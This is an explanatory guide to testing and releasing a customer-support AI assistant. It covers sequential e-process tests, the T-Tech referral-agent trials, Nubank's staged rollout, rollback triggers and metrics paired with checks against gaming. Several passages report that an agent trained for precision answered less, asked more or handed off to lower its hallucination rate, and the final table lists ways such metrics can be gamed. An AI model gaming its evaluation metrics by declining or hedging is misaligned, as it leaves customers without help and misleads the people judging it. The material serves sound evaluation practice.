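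Adding answers to a failed test has a similar effect. Suppose the team checks the result at 299, 473 and 628 answers and stops as soon as the version passes. Each check alone has a 5% chance of passing a version with a 1% rate, but the chance of passing at least one of the three is about 9%, and further checks would raise it.

A sequential test allows the team to check after every answer without raising this risk. The bank starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by about 1.0076 for each answer without a critical error and by 0.25 for each answer with one. The multipliers compare how likely each result is at a true rate of 0.25%, which the bank would be happy with, and at 1%, its limit:

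- no critical error: 0.9975 / 0.99 ≈ 1.0076
- critical error: 0.0025 / 0.01 = 0.25

The version passes if the score ever reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This requires a larger sample, so a version with no critical errors passes after 397 answers instead of 299, and one with a single critical error passes after 582 instead of 473.

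Statisticians call a running score of this kind an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, the confidence sequence, which gives an interval that stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

A sequential test limits the chance of a false pass when the bank checks one version repeatedly, but not when it keeps trying new versions. If the bank expects to try up to five versions, it could allow each a 1% chance of a false pass, which keeps the total chance at or below 5%. A version with no critical errors would then need 459 answers to pass instead of 299.

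The bank should use new questions for each test. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that when developers reuse a test set, they can learn its peculiarities, so later versions fit the test without being better. For cases where labels are expensive, the paper offers methods for reusing data that control the chance of approving even one unacceptable version. In either case, the bank should log every attempt, because a reported pass means little if nine earlier failures were left out.

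### The T-Tech support agent

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that the company T-Tech put through several kinds of test before full release. The agent answers questions about a referral programme that pays customers for inviting friends. It can look up records and rules but can't change anything. T-Tech wanted the agent to close more conversations without a human operator, provided that experts found critical errors in fewer than 5% of the conversation segments they reviewed.

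The first tests were offline and used 500 random conversations that the old bot had passed to an operator. GPT-5.5 judged the answers. The "hallucination rate" was the share of text answers that contained an unsupported statement, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. It therefore includes some answers with no unsupported claims. For example, telling an invited friend the size of the inviter's bonus counts as a fault even if the amount is correct, because the rules forbid disclosing it. The final version had a hallucination rate of 8.6%, and 6.3% of answers broke a rule, sometimes alongside another fault.

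The rate also depended heavily on the judge. Four judges gave the final version rates from 1.5% to 9.5%, although all four ranked it above a version trained to imitate GPT-5.5. Under an absolute limit of 5% on this rate, the final version would have passed or failed depending on the judge. T-Tech used the offline rate only to compare versions and kept the absolute limit for human review.

The developers trained some versions by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a higher reward for better answers. In one experiment, they rewarded only precision, or how well the evidence supported the answer's claims. The hallucination rate fell to 24.8%, from 32.5% with a reward that also gave credit for including verified facts from operators' replies. But the share of responses that addressed the customer's need also fell, from 68.3% to 61.8%, as did the share of conversations that got a text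 answer, from 81.2% to 77.6%. Stoianov and colleagues note that an agent can have a low hallucination rate because it answers less, asks more questions or hands off.

T-Tech then tested three of its own versions, GPT-5.5 and the old bot on real customers. The nine-day trial covered 19,118 customers, and each system received a random 10% of eligible traffic. Experts reviewed 800 conversations for each of T-Tech's versions.

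| Version | Hallucination rate, offline | Addressed the need, offline | Closed without an operator, live | Critical errors, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Rewarded for operators' style | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Final version | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The old bot closed 63.3% of conversations without an operator. All three versions met the 5% limit, so the limit alone wasn't enough to choose between them.

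The offline measures of helpfulness would have led to a worse choice. In a separate test, a judge compared answers with templates of good operator replies and preferred the style version to the final one in 74% of non-tied comparisons. Yet the style version closed fewer conversations than the final one and saved less than half as much operator time. The judge had agreed reasonably well with human annotators, so the problem is more likely that similarity to an operator's reply is a poor measure of whether an answer settles the customer's question.

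The final version then went on to an eight-day trial in which it and the old bot each handled 45% of eligible traffic. It closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Because a closed conversation may not mean the problem was solved, T-Tech also measured the share of customers who came back within 48 hours, which was 28.9% for the final version and 34.1% for the old bot. Average satisfaction was slightly lower with the final version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

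After the trial, experts reviewed 722 segments from the new agent without knowing which system had written them. An error category counted only if at least three of five assessors chose it. Five segments (0.7%) had critical errors, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.6%. This rate is well below T-Tech's 5% limit, but it would fail the fictional bank's 1% limit because the interval's upper bound is above 1%.

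A 5% limit may be acceptable for questions about referral bonuses. If the bank applied that limit to all 10,000 weekly answers, it could release an assistant that made almost 500 critical errors a week. T-Tech's reviewers also checked answers after customers had received them, which would be a problem for riskier subjects.

Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the 500 conversations to choose between versions may have made the results look too good. On a later sample, the final version still had a lower hallucination rate than the version that imitated GPT-5.5 (7.1% against 11.2%). After launch, reviewers found errors in 12% of 13,615 consultations. That figure includes minor errors, and the published monitoring results don't give a critical-error rate, so readers can't tell whether the agent still met its limit.

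### What other firms say they do

*Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, describes how Abridge, which makes software for clinical notes, tests new systems. Licensed clinicians see notes from the current and new systems side by side without knowing which is which. Abridge uses a sequential test, so it can stop the comparison early if the result is clear. A new system that passes goes first to specially trained clinicians who edit carefully and report problems. This is the company's own description, and it gives no results from the comparisons. Clinicians might prefer the new system's notes even if it makes rare, serious errors more often, so a hospital would want a separate limit on those errors.

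Morgan Stanley's account comes from an interview with an employee and from its supplier. In the interview, *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works* (Mishra, 2025), Kaitlin Elliott says that financial advisers and their support staff rated early answers, and that her team sorted the bad ones into groups such as inaccurate, incomplete or invented. The bank also gave an AI assistant and a human expert the same 25 questions and an hour to answer them. Elliott says that only the AI finished, that its answers were much better, and that this persuaded the bank's leadership and control staff to continue.

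That test was a reasonable basis for continuing a project, but it would be a weak release gate. Even 25 answers without a critical error would leave an upper bound of about 11% on the critical error rate. According to OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, the bank tests every use of AI before deployment and runs a set of sample questions every day. A daily test is a good way to notice when a supplier has changed a model without warning.

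### Staged release and rollback

Tests before release can't cover everything that customers do, so firms usually release a new version to a small share of customers first. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Brazilian digital bank Nubank starts each new version of its support agents at 1% to 5% of traffic. Staff watch satisfaction, errors, hand-offs and the share of customers who don't need a person. Gupta and colleagues warn that a team can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases to people and leaving the AI with the easy ones.

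Nubank found that versions with better offline scores also did better with customers, unlike T-Tech's style version. One possible reason is that Nubank tested offline for specific failures, such as not checking a card's delivery record, instead of resemblance to a good reply. Nubank had also used the offline scores to drop weak versions, so the comparison covers only the versions it kept.

Nubank now tests changes with simulated customers before the live stage. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which staff write down a hypothesis and a pass criterion, then run the old and new versions through the same simulator. If the difference is too small to decide between them, the versions go to a live trial. The simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. They wrote 50 words or fewer in only 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real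 customers. The simulator also replaces the bank's internal systems with invented responses, so it can't show whether a card order goes through.

A small live release can expose common faults, but it handles too few cases to measure rare ones well. At 5% of traffic, the fictional bank's new version would answer only about ten questions a week about mortgage deadlines, so collecting 500 answers would take almost a year. The bank could instead run the new version silently on all 200 weekly questions while customers receive the old version's answers. This would produce 500 answers in two and a half weeks without exposing customers to the new version's mistakes.

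Once customers see the new version, the bank needs rollback triggers that staff can apply without a meeting.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| One confirmed critical error | Switch off that topic until staff find the cause |
| Three critical errors within the first 40 randomly sampled answers, four within 86 or five within 132 | Return to the old version |
| Requests for a person stop reaching staff | Return to the old version |
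| The judge's flagged rate rises by a preset amount | Staff check a random sample within a day |

The numbers in the second row come from another sequential test. Each critical error multiplies the score by 4, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.97. The bank returns to the old version if the score reaches 20. If the true critical error rate is 1% or less, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

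Netflix uses the same principle to stop bad software releases. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that its engineers used to apply ordinary tests repeatedly to a small live release, which increased false alarms. The sequential test that replaced them compares the whole range of results instead of the average, because a release can lengthen the longest delays without changing the average. A bank could similarly miss a rise in critical errors if its overall error rate stayed the same. The new test also stops when any remaining difference is too small to matter, since a test that stops only when it finds harm may never end if there is none.

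Before each release, the bank should practise the rollback and check that the old version still works with the current index. Otherwise, the trigger may fire when the bank has no safe version to return to.

### Pairing each metric with a check

Once a team's release depends on a metric, the team has a reason to improve the number by the easiest route. Each metric therefore needs a second measure that gets worse when someone takes that route.

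| Metric | How to game it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported-claim rate | Decline hard questions or add easy claims | Share of answerable questions answered; rate per answer |
| False certainty rate | Hedge every answer | Number of right answers given without a hedge |
| Source freshness | Put new dates on old documents, or cite nothing | Share of answers that give an outdated fact, checked against the firm's live systems |
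| Accept-without-edit rate | Approve drafts without reading them | Share of seeded errors that reviewers miss |
| Control discoverability | Send everyone to a person, or leave out users whose app lacks the control | Share of all customers needing a person whose problem a person solves; waiting time |
| Time to recovery | Start the clock at detection and stop it at rollback | Time from the start of the fault to the last customer's correction |

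The share of questions answered needs its own minimum. If the bank reports that share without setting a minimum, a team under pressure can pass the gate by declining more questions.

The unsupported-claim rate and the false certainty rate are suitable for a release gate because the bank can calculate both from test questions before release. Control discoverability is also suitable if the bank recruits people to complete test tasks in the app that customers will use.

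The bank can test only part of source freshness before release. It can replace a fee table in a test copy of the index and check that the assistant switches to the new fee on the right day. But it can measure the real index lag and the number of customers affected only after release, when real documents change.

The accept-without-edit rate also needs real drafts and real reviewers, although a pilot can provide an early figure. The bank shouldn't set a minimum for it, because reviewers could meet it by reading less. The share of seeded errors reviewers miss is a better gate, and the bank can measure it before release by having staff review test drafts.

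The bank can't measure time to recovery from a real fault before release, but it can run a drill. It plants a fault in a test system and times how long staff take to switch off the topic, restore the old version and list the customers who would have received the wrong answer. A drill can't measure how long a real fault would go unnoticed, because staff know there is a fault to find.
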